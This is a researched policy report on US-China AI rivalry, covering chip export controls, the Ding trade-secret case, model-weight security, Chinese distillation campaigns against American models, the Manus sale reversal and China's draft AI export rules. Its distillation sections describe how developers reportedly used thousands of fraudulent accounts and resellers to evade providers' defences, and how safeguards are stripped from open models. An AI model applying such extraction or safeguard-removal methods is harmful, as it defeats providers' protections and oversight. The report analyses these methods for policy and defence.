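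Even so, the chip shortage has not produced a large gap between Chinese and American models. Epoch AI calculated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed American ones by seven months on average since 2023, and the best were still some months behind late in the year. The real gap may be wider, because the leading American companies have stronger models that they have not released. The gap reflects all the chips Chinese developers can use, whether bought, rented or smuggled, as well as better training methods and distillation, so a small gap does not show that chips are unimportant. A company with little compute can match models from several months earlier and still be unable to serve many customers or run many experiments.

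The evidence suggests that the controls have slowed Chinese AI development and made it more expensive, but have not stopped it. The length of the delay is unknown.

### Should the United States sell China chips?

Supporters of tight controls argue that total compute decides who leads in AI and that China can't make enough of its own. In a December 2025 letter to the commerce secretary, the House Select Committee on the CCP said that a Huawei system could outperform a comparable Nvidia one only by using more than five times as many chips. China has plenty of electricity for such systems, but too few chips to build them. On this view, every H200 sold to China adds compute that Huawei could not have supplied. BIS approved 880,000 of them, more than four times the number of chips the American government thought Huawei could make in 2025. Matt Pottinger, a former deputy national security adviser,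 told Congress that the sales would "supercharge" China's military modernisation, according to The Star's *Trump administration faces backlash over Nvidia H200 AI chip sales to China* (2026).

Critics argue that armies need few chips, and they are right about direct purchases. C4ADS found Chinese institutions, some with military ties, buying chips by the dozen, and no export control will stop purchases that small. But the PLA can also use open-weight models that Alibaba and DeepSeek train with far more compute than any military unit buys, so limits on civilian compute affect it too. This helps explain why the controls cover ordinary companies, and why they do so much harm to businesses with no military work.

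The Trump administration argues that selling older chips to China will keep it dependent on American technology. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said in 2025 that the aim was to get Chinese developers "addicted" to it. The argument has some merit, because most AI programmers use Nvidia's software and moving to another company's chips takes months of work. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek had tried to train a model on Huawei chips, failed, and gone back to Nvidia's. American sales also bring in money for research and for the Treasury.

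But China will stay dependent on American chips only if it keeps buying them, and Beijing has limited H200 imports to protect Chinese chipmakers. China can buy enough foreign chips to train its next models while Huawei catches up, then stop. The threat of ending sales also gives Washington less leverage than it seems to, because chips already sold keep working. And the H200 is still fairly advanced compared with what China can make. Renting out chips would preserve more control than selling them, but the November rule now restricts rentals.

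The opposite worry is that controls push China to do without American technology. Before 2022, Chinese developers had little reason to put up with Huawei's slower chips and worse software. Now they have one, and their orders pay for Huawei to improve. People who hold this view usually cite Nvidia's shrinking market share in China. In the long run, the United States could lose both the sales and the leverage that came with them.

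Supporters of controls answer that China was already trying to replace foreign chips, having set up its state chip fund in 2014, eight years before the controls. They add that orders alone can't overcome the separate American, Dutch and Japanese limits on chipmaking equipment. The controls did not create the policy of self-reliance, but they very likely gave Chinese chipmakers more customers. Beijing's response to the H200 suggests that relaxing the controls now may not reverse that.

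The value of the controls therefore depends largely on how soon AI brings large military advantages. If that happens within a few years, limiting China's compute now could be worth a stronger Huawei in the 2030s. If it takes longer, China has time to build its own chip supply, and the United States will have given up a large market for a temporary lead.

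## How are AI models and know-how stolen or copied?

Chip controls do little to stop someone from copying a file, questioning an engineer or saving a model's answers. A rival can gain access to an American developer's work through the developer's employees, its computer network or the service it sells to the public, or through sources an intelligence service recruits.

| Method | What a rival can gain | Best public evidence involving China and American AI developers |
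|---|---|---|
| An employee copies files | Designs, source code, possibly weights | One conviction for stealing trade secrets, now on appeal |
| An intelligence service recruits a source | Plans, advice, names, passwords | Claims by unnamed officials |
| Hackers enter the network | Anything on it, including weights | No publicly confirmed theft of a leading model |
| Distillation through disguised accounts | Training examples that pass on particular skills | Detailed company reports and an intelligence advisory |

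A conviction is the strongest evidence because a jury has heard both sides. Company reports can be detailed, but they come from competitors who choose what to publish.

### Linwei Ding and Google's files

Google hired Linwei Ding, a Chinese national, in 2019 to write software for its AI data centres. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), he uploaded more than 1,000 confidential files to a personal account between May 2022 and May 2023. He avoided immediate detection partly by pasting the files' contents into a notes app on his work laptop and converting the notes to PDFs before uploading them.

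The files described Google's own AI chips, its machines that use other companies' chips, a custom network card, and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer. The alleged trade secrets covered this infrastructure, not the weights of Google's models.

Ding was involved with two Chinese companies while still at Google. In June 2022 the head of Rongshu, a Beijing start-up, offered him the post of chief technology officer at 100,000 yuan a month (about $14,800), and he later met investors on its behalf. By May 2023 he had founded Zhisuan, a Shanghai company that planned to sell software for managing AI computing clusters. MiraclePlus, a Chinese start-up programme, agreed to invest in Zhisuan for a 7% stake. A Zhisuan document mentioned experience with Google's platform and said "we just need to replicate and upgrade it".

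In December 2023 Google noticed Ding uploading more files from China. He told an investigator that they were a record of his work, and he signed a statement that he had deleted everything. A colleague had been scanning Ding's badge at a Google building so that he seemed to be in California. The FBI searched Ding's home on 6 January 2024, the day before his one-way flight to Beijing.

In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding of seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage after an 11-day trial, according to Reuters' *Ex Google engineers conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*. On 20 August Judge Vince Chhabria acquitted him of all the espionage counts but upheld the theft convictions. On 1 September the judge sentenced him to one day less than a year in prison, followed by two years of supervised release. Ding must also pay about $189,000 in restitution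 and a fine. Miller's *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (2026) gives the fine as $2,500, but Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026) gives it as $25,000. Ding is appealing his conviction, and the Justice Department is appealing the acquittal.

### Did the Chinese state direct the theft?

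Prosecutors did not have to prove that a foreign government sponsored the theft or received the secrets. According to Courthouse News, Chhabria had ruled earlier that intending or knowing that the theft would benefit such a government was enough.

There was some evidence of state links. Ding had applied to a state talent programme, writing that his product would help China match international standards in computing power. A company memo discussed selling to government agencies and universities. The Justice Department said in *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* that Ding had also meant to help two state-controlled entities with an AI supercomputer and custom chips.

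The espionage counts failed because the uploads behind them took place in spring 2023, while the plans involving the state dated from late that year. Chhabria said it was a "real stretch" to infer the necessary intent at the time of the uploads, according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of Chinese economic espionage charges*. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026) quotes his finding that nothing at trial linked Ding's colleagues in China to the government. Chhabria wrote that by late 2023 Ding had merely developed an intent to "make money off the Chinese government".

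The courts have so far found a theft for private gain. Beijing's policies may still have encouraged it, since subsidies and talent programmes reward people who bring useful knowledge to China, possibly regardless of how they got it. But the Justice Department has yet to prove in a case of AI theft that the Chinese state directed it. The department has had trouble with such charges in other industries too. In July 2026 it dropped a 15-year-old prosecution of the state-owned Pangang Group, according to Sidley's *DOJ Ends 15-Year-Old Economic Espionage Case*.

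Google has also lost secrets to an American competitor. Anthony Levandowski, an engineer on its self-driving cars, downloaded files before founding a company that Uber bought. He pleaded guilty to trade-secret theft in 2020 and was sentenced to 18 months in prison, a longer sentence than Ding's. President Trump later pardoned him.

There is no public evidence that Zhisuan built a working system from Google's files. The chip designs would be of limited use because American export rules cover most advanced chip factories. The cluster software could have been more useful, because it addresses a problem every large developer has, but much of it was written for Google's hardware. Chhabria called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*.

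Google already logged employees' uploads, restricted access to sensitive files and compared badge scans with the location of network logins. These measures produced evidence used to convict Ding, but not until more than a year after he began copying files. Companies can make such thefts harder by blocking uploads to personal accounts and requiring a second person to approve bulk copying.

### Recruitment

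Companies can legally hire a rival's engineers, who may use their general skills and experience in the new job. An engineer can also explain things that files often leave out, such as why the team chose one design over another. This knowledge may stay useful longer than any single model.

An intelligence service may prefer a source who stays with the company. The clearest evidence of this comes from aviation. Xu Yanjun, an officer of China's Ministry of State Security, invited a GE Aviation engineer to give a talk at a Chinese university, then began asking him for technical information. The engineer cooperated with the FBI, and an American jury convicted Xu of attempted economic espionage in 2021.

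No comparable conviction involving an AI developer is publicly known. The suspicions about Megaspeed's former chief executive rest largely on claims by unnamed officials. Companies can require staff to report outside jobs, brief them on how recruiters approach people, and limit what any one person can see. These precautions work poorly against someone who reveals only what they remember.

### Intrusion and the security of model weights

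Hackers who steal a model's weights can use the model without its owner monitoring them, train it for military work and remove its safeguards. They would still need many chips to run it for large numbers of users, and they would not learn how to build its successor. New models appear every few months, so the stolen one would soon be out of date.

As of early December 2026, nobody has publicly confirmed the theft of a leading closed model's weights by China or anyone else. Copying weights leaves the original in place, so a company might not notice a theft, or might notice and keep quiet. Weights have leaked in other ways. Meta's first Llama model spread online in 2023, about a week after Meta began sharing it with approved researchers. In 2024 the French developer Mistral confirmed that an employee of one of its customers had leaked a model.

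In 2023 a hacker broke into an internal OpenAI forum and copied discussions of its technology, but not its models. The New York Times reported that OpenAI believed the hacker was a private individual. American agencies regularly describe Chinese attacks on other targets, for example in *China-Linked Hacking Group QTFY Targets Military and Critical Infrastructure* (FBI, NSA and CNMF, 2026). Such attacks make it plausible that Chinese hackers have also tried to break into AI developers' systems, but they do not show that any succeeded.

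Large model files are easier to protect because they take longer to copy. DeepSeek's V3 has 671 billion weights, which take up about 670 gigabytes at one byte each. If a company capped outgoing traffic at 10 megabits a second, copying them out would take about six days, long enough for someone to notice. Anthropic adopted limits of this kind in 2025. Companies can also keep weights encrypted until they reach the chip and require two people to approve access. Bandwidth limits don't protect small files, though, and a page of notes on a new training method could be worth more than a model that will be obsolete in six months.

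### How distillation works

Distillation, which trains one model to imitate another, requires only the other model's answers. For example, a company that wants its model to solve geometry problems could send 100,000 problems to a stronger model, save the worked solutions, discard those with wrong results, and train its own model to predict the rest word by word. Its model would then tend to approach new geometry problems in much the same way as the stronger one.

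Those examples would teach it little about tax law, because distillation transfers the skills that the questions cover. It works best when the weaker model already has the necessary background knowledge. It does not reproduce everything the stronger model learned in training, or the methods its developer used.

An outsider also gets less information than the owner. At each step, a language model calculates a probability for every possible next word, perhaps 70% for "ship" and 20% for "boat". The owner can train a smaller model on all these probabilities. An outsider normally gets only the chosen word, and many companies also hide some or all of the model's intermediate reasoning.

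DeepSeek's research on R1 shows how effective distillation can be. DeepSeek trained a medium-sized Qwen model on about 800,000 examples produced with R1, and the model scored 72.6% on a hard mathematics competition. The same Qwen model scored 47% when DeepSeek trained it by trial and error instead. But DeepSeek was distilling its own model and had R1's full reasoning, so a company copying a foreign model might gain less.

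### What OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed

On 12 February 2026 OpenAI sent the House Select Committee on China a memo accusing DeepSeek of trying to "free-ride" on American work. A Bloomberg report carried by the Taipei Times (2026) said OpenAI had detected new methods of evading its defences. Seetharaman and Arámburo reported for Reuters that accounts linked to DeepSeek employees had used third-party services to hide where their requests came from. According to Just Security, OpenAI also said the employees had written code to collect outputs automatically. OpenAI is not known to have published how many accounts or exchanges were involved.

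Eleven days later, Anthropic said in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) that three Chinese developers had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models.

| Developer | Exchanges | Share of total | Main targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | About 79% | Coding and tool use by AI agents |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | About 21% | Agents, coding, data analysis, computer vision |
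| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | About 1% | Reasoning, grading, rewording politically sensitive answers |

DeepSeek, the most famous of the three, had by far the fewest exchanges with Claude. Its requests could still have been valuable because it asked Claude to grade answers, and a developer can use such grades to train its own model by trial and error.

Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so the developers allegedly bought access from resellers that ran large networks of accounts. When Anthropic closed an account, the reseller replaced it. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with requests from unrelated customers.

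Anthropic says it identified the developers with "high confidence" from internet addresses, request data and, in some cases, information from other companies. It traced DeepSeek's accounts to particular researchers. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within a day. These details make the account fairly convincing, but Anthropic has not published the underlying logs. It also competes with the companies it accused, and it used the disclosure to argue for chip controls it already supported.

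If an average exchange contained 1,000 to 2,000 tokens, the 16 million exchanges would total 16 billion to 32 billion tokens. That is at most about 0.2% of the text DeepSeek trained V3 on, far too little to replace ordinary training. But the exchanges number about 20 times the examples DeepSeek used in its R1 experiment, so they could make a large difference in the final stages, when developers teach a model to reason, write code and act as an agent.

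### What the US government and Congress found

In April Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, accused foreign entities, mainly in China, of "industrial-scale campaigns" to distil American models, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). He acknowledged that the copies did not match the originals' full capabilities, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026).

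The National Security Agency, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA went further on 8 September and named six companies: DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (Zhipu's international name). The companies had obtained billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok through millions of requests, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*. Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) reported that the agencies said the Chinese government was likely aware of this. That is a judgement rather than an established fact, and awareness would not show that the government directed the activity.

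The agencies also called distillation the core of the companies' development strategy, "not merely a supplement", according to CyberScoop. The House Homeland Security Committee and its partner similarly concluded in their joint report of November 2026 that much of China's apparent progress rests on abilities extracted from American models. They relied partly on the September advisory, so their report is not independent of it. They also found that American firms help supply the data Chinese developers use to train models.

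Another select committee report, *Buy What It Can, Steal What It Must*, alleges more broadly that Beijing uses smuggling and fraud to gain control of the whole AI supply chain, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US Congressional Committee accuses China of using smuggling and industrial-scale fraud* (2026).

The public evidence that large-scale distillation took place is much stronger than the evidence that it explains most of China's progress. Testing whether it does would require training the same Chinese model with and without the American outputs, and nobody has published such a comparison. Chinese developers have also published efficient training methods that they could not have learned from Claude's answers alone, and researchers elsewhere have adopted these methods.

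Anthropic warns that distilled models are unlikely to keep the original model's safeguards and that foreign armies could use them. Open-weight models pose the same danger whether or not they were distilled. The House committees note that someone can remove the safeguards from Zhipu's latest open-weight model with a few thousand dollars' worth of computing.

### The replies from China

DeepSeek had partly answered the accusation in September 2025, when *Nature* published its R1 paper. It said that it had not deliberately trained V3's base model on synthetic data, but that web pages in its training data contained many answers generated by OpenAI's models. That could explain some resemblance between the models, but not the accounts that OpenAI and Anthropic described later. The three companies that Anthropic named did not immediately respond to reporters.

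Beijing has replied in general terms. In October 2026, responding to sanctions over the Ding case, the commerce ministry said China's AI achievements had "nothing to do with" stolen trade secrets and credited long-term research, investment and open cooperation (ABC News, *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer*, 2026). It did not discuss particular accounts or requests.

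### Is distillation theft?

Distillation itself is ordinary practice, as Anthropic and the American agencies both acknowledge. Companies distil their own large models to make cheaper ones. In 2023 Stanford researchers spent less than $600 training a version of Llama on 52,000 examples from an OpenAI model, and published the results.

American developers generally forbid customers from using model outputs to build competing models, so the alleged campaigns would breach their terms of use. Suing a Chinese company over this would be difficult, especially if a reseller opened the accounts. Using false identities or payment details might also be fraud.

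It is less clear whether distillation is theft of trade secrets. American law permits reverse engineering (studying a product to find out how it works) but treats misrepresentation as an improper way to obtain a secret. A distiller that used false names might therefore lose that defence. The developer would still have to show that answers it sells to the public reveal a secret. Copyright offers little help, because American law does not protect text that has no human author.

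Critics also see a double standard. American developers trained their models on vast amounts of other people's writing, often without permission, and Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to authors whose books it had taken from pirate websites. This weakens the argument that learning from someone else's work is itself theft, though it does not excuse fake accounts. On the published facts, the campaigns look most like breach of contract by deception.

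### American spying on China

China makes similar accusations against the United States. On 9 December 2026 Mao Ning, a foreign ministry spokesperson, said that American intelligence agencies had "stolen trade secrets from other countries". She gave no examples, but files leaked by Edward Snowden and reported in 2014 show that the National Security Agency broke into Huawei's network and copied source code. The agency wanted to learn about Huawei's links to the PLA and to spy on customers who used its equipment.

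The US government says it does not steal secrets to help American companies compete. A 2022 executive order forbids using signals intelligence for that purpose but allows collecting trade secrets to protect national security. This distinction becomes hard to maintain when officials treat a commercial lead in AI as a matter of national security.

Mao was responding to a Washington Post report about a new CIA unit that briefs American AI companies. According to Stan (2026), *China ‘gravely concerned’ by report of CIA intelligence for US AI labs*, the report relied on one current and two former officials. They said the unit tells companies where Chinese AI is advancing or struggling and which American technologies Chinese spies are after. Two officials named OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Elon Musk's SpaceXSI, but the Post could not confirm which companies take part or how detailed the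 briefings are.

Warning a company that spies are targeting it is ordinary counterintelligence, but telling it where its competitors are struggling could help it decide what to build, which is closer to the conduct Washington condemns in Beijing. No published evidence shows that the CIA has given companies Chinese code, weights or designs. Judged by the same standard as the unnamed officials' claims about Megaspeed, the unit's existence is plausible but unconfirmed.

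### The response and its costs

Anthropic has built software to spot coordinated accounts and requests meant to extract a model's reasoning. It also shares technical clues with other developers, cloud companies and the authorities. Sharing matters because a reseller blocked by one company can move to another. The White House has also promised to share intelligence with American developers, according to The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand*.

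In October 2026 the State Department used the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act to sanction Zhisuan, MiraclePlus and three entities linked to MiraclePlus. OFAC's *Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of 2022 (PAIPA) Designations* (2026) lists the penalties, which freeze property under American jurisdiction and forbid nearly all transactions except importing goods. The government first used the law in February 2026, against a Russian broker of stolen trade secrets, according to King & Spalding's *U.S. Sanctions Foreign Companies and Executive for Brokering Trade Secrets* (2026).

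Sanctions require no criminal trial, so officials can punish companies that prosecutors cannot reach, but those companies also get less chance to contest the evidence. The State Department's reported case against MiraclePlus is that it gave Zhisuan seed money in exchange for a stake, which does not show that MiraclePlus knew about Google's files. The House committees also want to penalize illicit distillation. Sanctions on Alibaba or DeepSeek would be far more disruptive than sanctions on a start-up, because many American companies use their models. In July, China Daily's *US warned over AI sanctions threat* (2026) reported a warning against such measures.

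The defences also make AI less open. Hiding a model's reasoning deprives distillers of good training examples, but independent researchers lose evidence of how the model reaches its answers. Anthropic has tightened checks on accounts for education, security research and start-ups because distillers often exploited them, so honest students and small companies must now pass stricter checks too. Fear of copying also gives developers another reason to publish less of their research.

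Suspicion of espionage can also harm innocent employees of Chinese origin. Nanotechnologist Anming Hu was one such case, and a judge acquitted him in 2021 (Thomas, 2021, *Judge Acquits Nanotechnologist as Pressure Mounts on DOJ China Initiative*). In April 2025, Judge Chhabria said he "can't shake the feeling" that prosecutors would not have brought the Ding case if it had involved another country, according to Law360's *USA v. Ding*. He later rejected Ding's claim that prosecutors had improperly excluded jurors of Chinese descent.

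Treating all researchers from China as suspects could also weaken American companies. The think tank MacroPolo found that 38% of top AI researchers at American institutions in 2022 had taken their first degree in China, slightly more than had done so in the United States. If employers distrust them all, some will leave for Chinese competitors and lawfully take their experience with them. Employees' conduct is a better guide to who will steal than their nationality. Google caught Ding through an upload alert, its network logs and news of his appearance at an investor conference, which would have exposed an employee from any country.

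## How does China limit foreign money and the export of its own AI?

Chinese officials also worry that a rival will get technology through investment, company sales and departing engineers. In 2026 they made Meta give up a start-up it had bought, told leading AI companies to get permission before taking American money, and proposed export controls on advanced AI.

### Manus leaves China

Manus is an AI agent that browses the web, writes reports and analyses data with little supervision. *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026) traces its developer, Butterfly Effect, to 2022, when the company had offices in Beijing and Wuhan. The agent came out in March 2025, and within eight months it was bringing in revenue at a rate of $100 million a year.

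Benchmark, a Californian venture fund, led a $75 million funding round for Manus in spring 2025 that reportedly valued the company at $500 million. Semafor reported that May that the US Treasury had asked Benchmark whether the deal fell under US outbound investment rules. Benchmark's lawyers had reportedly concluded that it didn't, partly because Manus ran on other companies' models and had not trained its own. The Treasury is not known to have penalised Benchmark, but its proposed rules would remove that defence because they cover almost anything that runs on a model.

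That summer the company closed its Chinese offices, laid off staff and moved its headquarters to Singapore. China Money Network's *China Blocks Meta-Manus Deal Amid Tightened Investment Rules* (2026) says the move let the parent company get around American limits on investing in Chinese AI. The move came too late to help with Benchmark's round, but it made the company easier to sell to an American buyer.

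Meta bought Manus on 29 December 2025 for more than $2 billion, about four times its value in Benchmark's round. Many in China saw the sale as a trick. *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* (Rong, 2026), an article in the magazine 南风窗, describes the Singapore company as a shell for technology developed in China. It quotes a research institute at Fudan University that called this going abroad "by taking a bath", meaning the company had washed off its origins.

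### Beijing reverses the sale

China's commerce ministry began examining Meta's purchase of Manus in January. On 27 April the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, prohibited the purchase through its office that reviews foreign investment for security risks, and ordered the parties to undo it. Meta said the deal had "complied fully with applicable law", according to *Manus splits from Meta after China orders reversal of $2bn deal* (2026).

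The order applied to a deal between foreign parties, since the buyer was American and the seller was by then Singaporean. Beijing may have had some leverage over Meta because Chinese exporters buy a lot of advertising from it, even though Meta runs no social network in China.

The two companies separated in June, and Manus announced its independence on 11 August. It told some users that it would delete everything they had made with the agent since the sale, and gave them until 23 August to save copies. Deleting data cannot remove what Meta's engineers learned during the roughly five months Meta owned Manus, and no public evidence shows how much they learned.

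Manus's founders took back control, but the company's ownership was still unsettled at the start of September, according to China Money Network's *Manus Resumes Independent Operations After China Blocks Meta’s $2 Billion Deal* (2026). In October Manus raised more than $500 million. China Money Network's *Manus Secures Over $500 Million Funding Post China’s Rejection of Meta’s Acquisition* (2026) names Boyu Capital and IDG Capital as the lead investors, joined by Tencent, ZhenFund and HSG, formerly Sequoia's Chinese arm. Manus did not disclose its valuation, but it had reportedly sought $4 billion, twice what Meta agreed to pay.

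Manus is also reopening its Beijing office and hiring heavily, according to *DeepSeek Raises $12B+, Manus Lands $500M After Its Meta Split* (Peng, 2026). From Beijing's point of view, the intervention worked, because a company that had left China now has Chinese investors and is recruiting there again. But the intervention may deter other founders, who have learned that the government can cancel a sale months after the buyer has taken over.

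### Permission for American money

Also in April 2026, Chinese officials told leading technology companies, including Moonshot, to refuse American capital unless the government approved it. Press reports describe these instructions, but no rule has been published, so there is no official list of the companies covered or definition of American capital.

An American fund that wants to buy shares directly from Moonshot clearly needs approval. It is less clear whether approval is needed when a Chinese fund invests and some of its limited partners are American universities or pension funds, or when an American buys shares in a Chinese AI company on the Hong Kong exchange. A broad reading of the approval requirement would cut off far more money than a narrow one.

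The investors named in Manus's October round are all Chinese firms. That fits China's instructions but doesn't prove that they caused it, because American funds had already been pulling back from China and American law restricts many of the same deals. If the Treasury finishes its proposed ban, most new American investment in private Chinese AI developers will be illegal whatever Beijing decides. China's instructions would then matter mainly if Washington later relaxed its own rules. The instructions also do less harm to Chinese companies than they once would have, because state funds and large Chinese companies can replace much of the money.

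The State Council's regulations on outbound investment took effect on 1 July 2026. Rong explains that they govern how Chinese AI companies move their people and shares abroad, while a separate export catalogue lists the technologies that need protection.

### The draft export controls

Since 2001, China has kept a catalogue of technologies that companies may not export, or may export only with a licence. On 16 October 2026, the commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI and the rest in biomedicine and solar power. The AI entries cover large models, agents, computing clusters and information processing, according to the commerce ministry's Announcement No. 48 (商务部, 2026). The public could comment until 15 November.

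The draft would treat exports very differently depending on what moves and where it ends up.

| Treatment | Examples |
|---|---|
| Outside the controls | Technology already public through open release or academic papers; foreign customers' use of a model through a website, app or programming interface |
| Automatic licence | New open-source releases; a Chinese company's own data centres abroad; having chips manufactured abroad; joint research using foreign resources |
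| Ordinary licence | Installing a restricted model on a foreign customer's servers; AI that helps find software vulnerabilities |
| Banned | AI that generates and mutates malicious code; models trained on what China classes as "core data"; high-performance agents built for defence or core government work |

According to Rong, a model is restricted, and its core technology needs a licence, if training took at least 10^26 operations, if it has at least 2 trillion weights, or if it ranks among the world's ten most capable. Kimi K3, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max and Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 all exceed 2 trillion weights. DeepSeek's V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion but is restricted because it ranks in the top ten.

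The draft controls would affect ERNIE 5.0 most, because Baidu has not released its weights. They would exempt models whose weights are already public, including DeepSeek's V4-Pro, which has a licence that lets anyone use its weights, and the open versions of Kimi and Qwen.

The ranking test could be awkward to apply. A company can count a model's weights before it signs a contract, but the model's place in the top ten depends on what competitors release and who does the ranking. The tests for agents are more exact. One covers agents that can split a job into at least 20 steps with a specified accuracy, and another covers agents that can choose among at least 200 outside tools.

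The weights threshold has no American counterpart, but the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule also used the figure of 10^26 operations and exempted open models. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it was dropping that rule, 17 months before China proposed something similar.

### Why online access stays free

In answers to reporters (2026), China's commerce ministry said that export controls apply when restricted technology moves from China to another country. If a hospital in Brazil sends questions to a model in Shanghai, the model's weights stay in China. If the developer installs the model on the hospital's own servers, the weights leave the country and the developer needs a licence.

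The commerce ministry's exemption keeps a large export business going, but it does not stop a foreign company from querying a restricted Chinese model through its programming interface and training its own model on the answers, a practice called distillation. American developers say Chinese companies have done the same to their models. The Chinese developer's terms of use might still forbid it.

In July, Reuters reported that Chinese officials had talked to Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI about limiting foreign access to the most advanced models, including unreleased ones (AsiaOne, *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*, 2026). The October draft is milder than the limits they discussed, and the ministry says it listened to major companies while writing it.

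### Registration until the list is final

One part of the announcement took effect at once. Until the revised catalogue is in force, companies must register with the commerce ministry before exporting any technology on the draft list, including exports they have already begun. They must register if they:

- transfer ownership of the technology to someone abroad;
- license it for use abroad;
- come under a foreign owner or controller;
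- receive a notice from the ministry telling them to register.

The company names the recipient, the destination, the technology's intended use and the expected price. It also has to decide for itself whether its technology is on the list.

DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered by 22 October for open releases and overseas licensing, according to a social media account linked to the state broadcaster. *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) calls this an approval, but the announcement requests information from companies and does not say they must wait for permission. Stan (2026) reports in *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* that the social media account also said AI companies could carry on selling as usual.

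The rule on foreign owners would apply to companies that follow Manus's route. If Butterfly Effect moved its Chinese technology to a Singapore parent today, and its agent met the thresholds, it would probably have to register before the move, well before any American buyer appeared. Ting Peng, a trade lawyer quoted in China Money Network's *China Proposes New Export Controls on AI Technology* (2026), expects the registration duty to affect investments and company sales as well as ordinary technology deals.

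### Travel and Nvidia chips

The evidence for travel restrictions is weaker. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that Chinese authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States, partly for fear that they would reveal confidential information. Those who went anyway were to report their plans first. The newspaper cited unnamed sources, and no published rule bars AI staff in general from traveling or emigrating.

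There is better evidence that officials have discouraged companies from buying Nvidia's chips. In July 2025 China's internet regulator publicly summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in the H20. Nvidia denied that its chips had "backdoors". In September the Financial Times reported that the regulator had told large technology companies to stop buying another Nvidia chip made for China. Beijing later limited imports of the H200 too. These measures keep foreign technology out, so they have less to do with leakage than with protecting Chinese chipmakers and reducing dependence on a supplier that Washington can cut off.

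### How the two systems compare

| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Stated purpose | Deny China military and intelligence advantages | Protect national security and prevent misuse of AI |
| What exports are restricted | Mainly chips and chipmaking equipment | Closed models, agents, clusters and chip designs, under the draft |
| Which countries | Strictest for China and other named countries | All, with easier treatment for some partners |
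| Foreign investment | Published rules; case-by-case review | Case-by-case review; unpublished instructions on American capital |
| Challenging a decision | Limited, but independent courts hear some cases | Security reviews are final; courts are not independent |

American investment rules are broader than China's. The Treasury's proposal would cover almost every kind of AI system, while most entries in China's draft have technical thresholds. American chip controls also apply to foreign-made goods that depend on American technology. But China's order to undo the Manus sale shows that its officials, too, will intervene in deals between foreign companies.

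Both governments publish many of their export rules and ask for comments, but keep individual decisions mostly secret. The public saw the H200 licence records only because a congressional committee released them. The clearest difference is that China has unpublished instructions on American capital. Companies cannot check whether officials apply them consistently, and investors may not know they exist until a deal falls through.

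American companies also have limited rights of appeal. Courts cannot overrule the president's security judgement on a foreign investment, and federal law exempts export controls from much of the usual judicial review. But in 2014 an appeals court ruled that Ralls, a Chinese-owned company ordered to sell its American wind farms, had a right to see the unclassified evidence against it and reply. China's Foreign Investment Law makes security review decisions final. Chinese law allows a company refused a technology export licence to appeal to the authorities or sue, but the courts answer to the Communist Party.

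### Are the rules a response to the other side?

Some Chinese measures clearly respond to American actions. In August 2020, weeks after President Trump ordered ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business, Beijing added recommendation algorithms to the same export catalogue, which gave it a say in any sale. According to Rong, the Manus case pushed the government towards the latest revision. In July, Yang (2026) reported in *China weighs stricter AI and chip export curbs* that officials also wanted the new controls to cover foreign purchases of start-ups.

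The ministry says the revision is routine and not aimed at any country. This claim is hard to accept for the measures on American capital, but more believable for the catalogue as a whole. Twelve of the 40 proposed entries concern solar manufacturing, where Chinese companies lead the world and have an obvious commercial reason to keep their methods at home. The ban on exporting AI that writes malicious code would make sense even if China had no rival. *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, quotes analysts who say China now needs such controls because it exports technology as well as importing it.

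The US Treasury published its proposed investment ban on 22 October, six days after China's draft. Wendy Cutler, a former American trade negotiator, had just warned that Washington might retaliate, but six days is too short to write such regulations. Each government was mostly carrying out plans it already had. Congress had required the American rules the previous December, and Chinese officials had been discussing their own controls since at least July.

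The two sets of rules still reinforce each other, whatever their origins. A start-up's Chinese roots give Washington a reason to keep American money out and Beijing a reason to keep American buyers away. Start-ups could once get around both sets of rules by moving to Singapore. After Manus, a Chinese founder who wants American investors has a strong reason to start the company and develop its technology abroad from the beginning. China would then lose the engineers it is trying to keep.

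## Has the rivalry weakened cooperation on AI safety?

In autumn 2026, the US and Chinese governments were drafting new limits on investment and exports while also arranging regular talks on the dangers of AI. They now discuss those dangers more often than in 2023, but they have put little in writing and made no binding commitments. The rivalry has most clearly damaged joint research between American and Chinese scientists, although no published study appears to measure its effect on AI safety research in particular.

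### From Bletchley to Lima

At a summit at Bletchley Park in England on 1 and 2 November 2023, the United States, China, 26 other countries and the European Union endorsed the first international declaration on the safety of advanced AI. The Bletchley Declaration warned that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". It promised joint work on identifying the risks but set no limits on what anyone could build.

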